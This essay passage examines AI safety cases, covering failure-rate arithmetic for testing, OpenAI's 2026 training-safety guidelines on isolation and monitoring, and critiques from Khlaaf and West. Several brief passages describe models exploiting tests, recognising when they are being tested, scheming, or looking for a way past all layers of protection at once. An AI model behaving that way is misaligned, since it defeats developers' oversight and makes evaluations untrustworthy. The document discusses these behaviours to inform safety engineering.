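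Engineers can define "safe enough" as a number. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail up to one time in ten, and at the highest no more than one time in 10,000. If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $n\approx3/p$. Engineers who relied on testing alone would therefore need about 30 faultless tests for the lowest level and 30,000 for the highest.

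AI companies can run 30,000 tests and still miss a rare failure. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about 100 times in ten million uses. This calculation assumes that tests resemble real use, which is false if a model can tell them apart.

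Engineers reduce the need for testing by calculating failure rates. If a pump and its backup fail independently, each one time in a thousand, both will fail together one time in a million. Engineers can often check that the failures are independent, because they know what would stop both pumps, such as a power cut. AI developers also use several layers of protection, including isolation and monitoring, but a capable model could look for a way past all of them at once.

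For a while, developers could avoid the question of what goals a model has. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so testing for those abilities was enough. Like Bethe's argument that a bomb could not heat the air enough to ignite it, this argument doesn't depend on what the system would do if it had the means. But it stops working as models improve. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's own framework, according to Help Net Security. Once a model has dangerous abilities, developers also need an argument about how it will behave. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper by researchers from several organizations, sketches such an argument for scheming but warns that it lacks details a strong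 case would need.

OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

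The guidelines ask developers to check their training data, penalize models that exploit the tests and track whether models recognize when they are being tested. They also ask for stronger isolation, records that nobody can alter and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. According to thezvi, they also ask developers to record dissenting views, list the remaining risks and get approval from senior leaders. He thinks full adoption would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on lists of risks. The designers of Castle Bravo had better reasons to trust their list of reactions, but it left out an important one.

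Much of this is ordinary good engineering, and the isolation measures don't depend on knowing a model's goals. OpenAI seems to agree that it has to rely on them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says the company had introduced safety cases as a process but "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it trains frontier models without live internet access. According to the same post, the Hugging Face incident showed why isolation alone isn't enough either. The company therefore combines layers of protection and tests them by having its strongest models attack them. These tests provide useful evidence about those models, but less about stronger ones.

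Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, had already accused AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow the terms of safety engineering without its standards. In a traditional safety case, engineers show that a system meets an existing risk limit, but Google DeepMind's framework used the safety case to help set the target. Khlaaf and West also object to claims that a model will not "undermine" safety measures or cause "catastrophe" when nobody has defined or quantified those terms. They reject the idea of proving a general-purpose model safe in general, because aircraft regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its intended use.

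OpenAI admits that its safety cases fall short, so it isn't pretending that they are adequate, but the admission doesn't meet the demand for a standard. Under the guidelines, according to thezvi, the company's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a run. Khlaaf and West think that engineers should estimate risks and that society should decide which ones to accept, a view they take from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis.

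Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the yearly probability that it happens. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which averages about 4 in 10,000 per year, or four times Starr's limit. Forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38 percent, which comes to about half the limit. Khlaaf and West would probably reject this use of Starr's number, because they regard existential risk from AI as speculative. They would be right that these forecasts are only opinions, but a developer trying to show that the risk is below the limit would have no better inputs.
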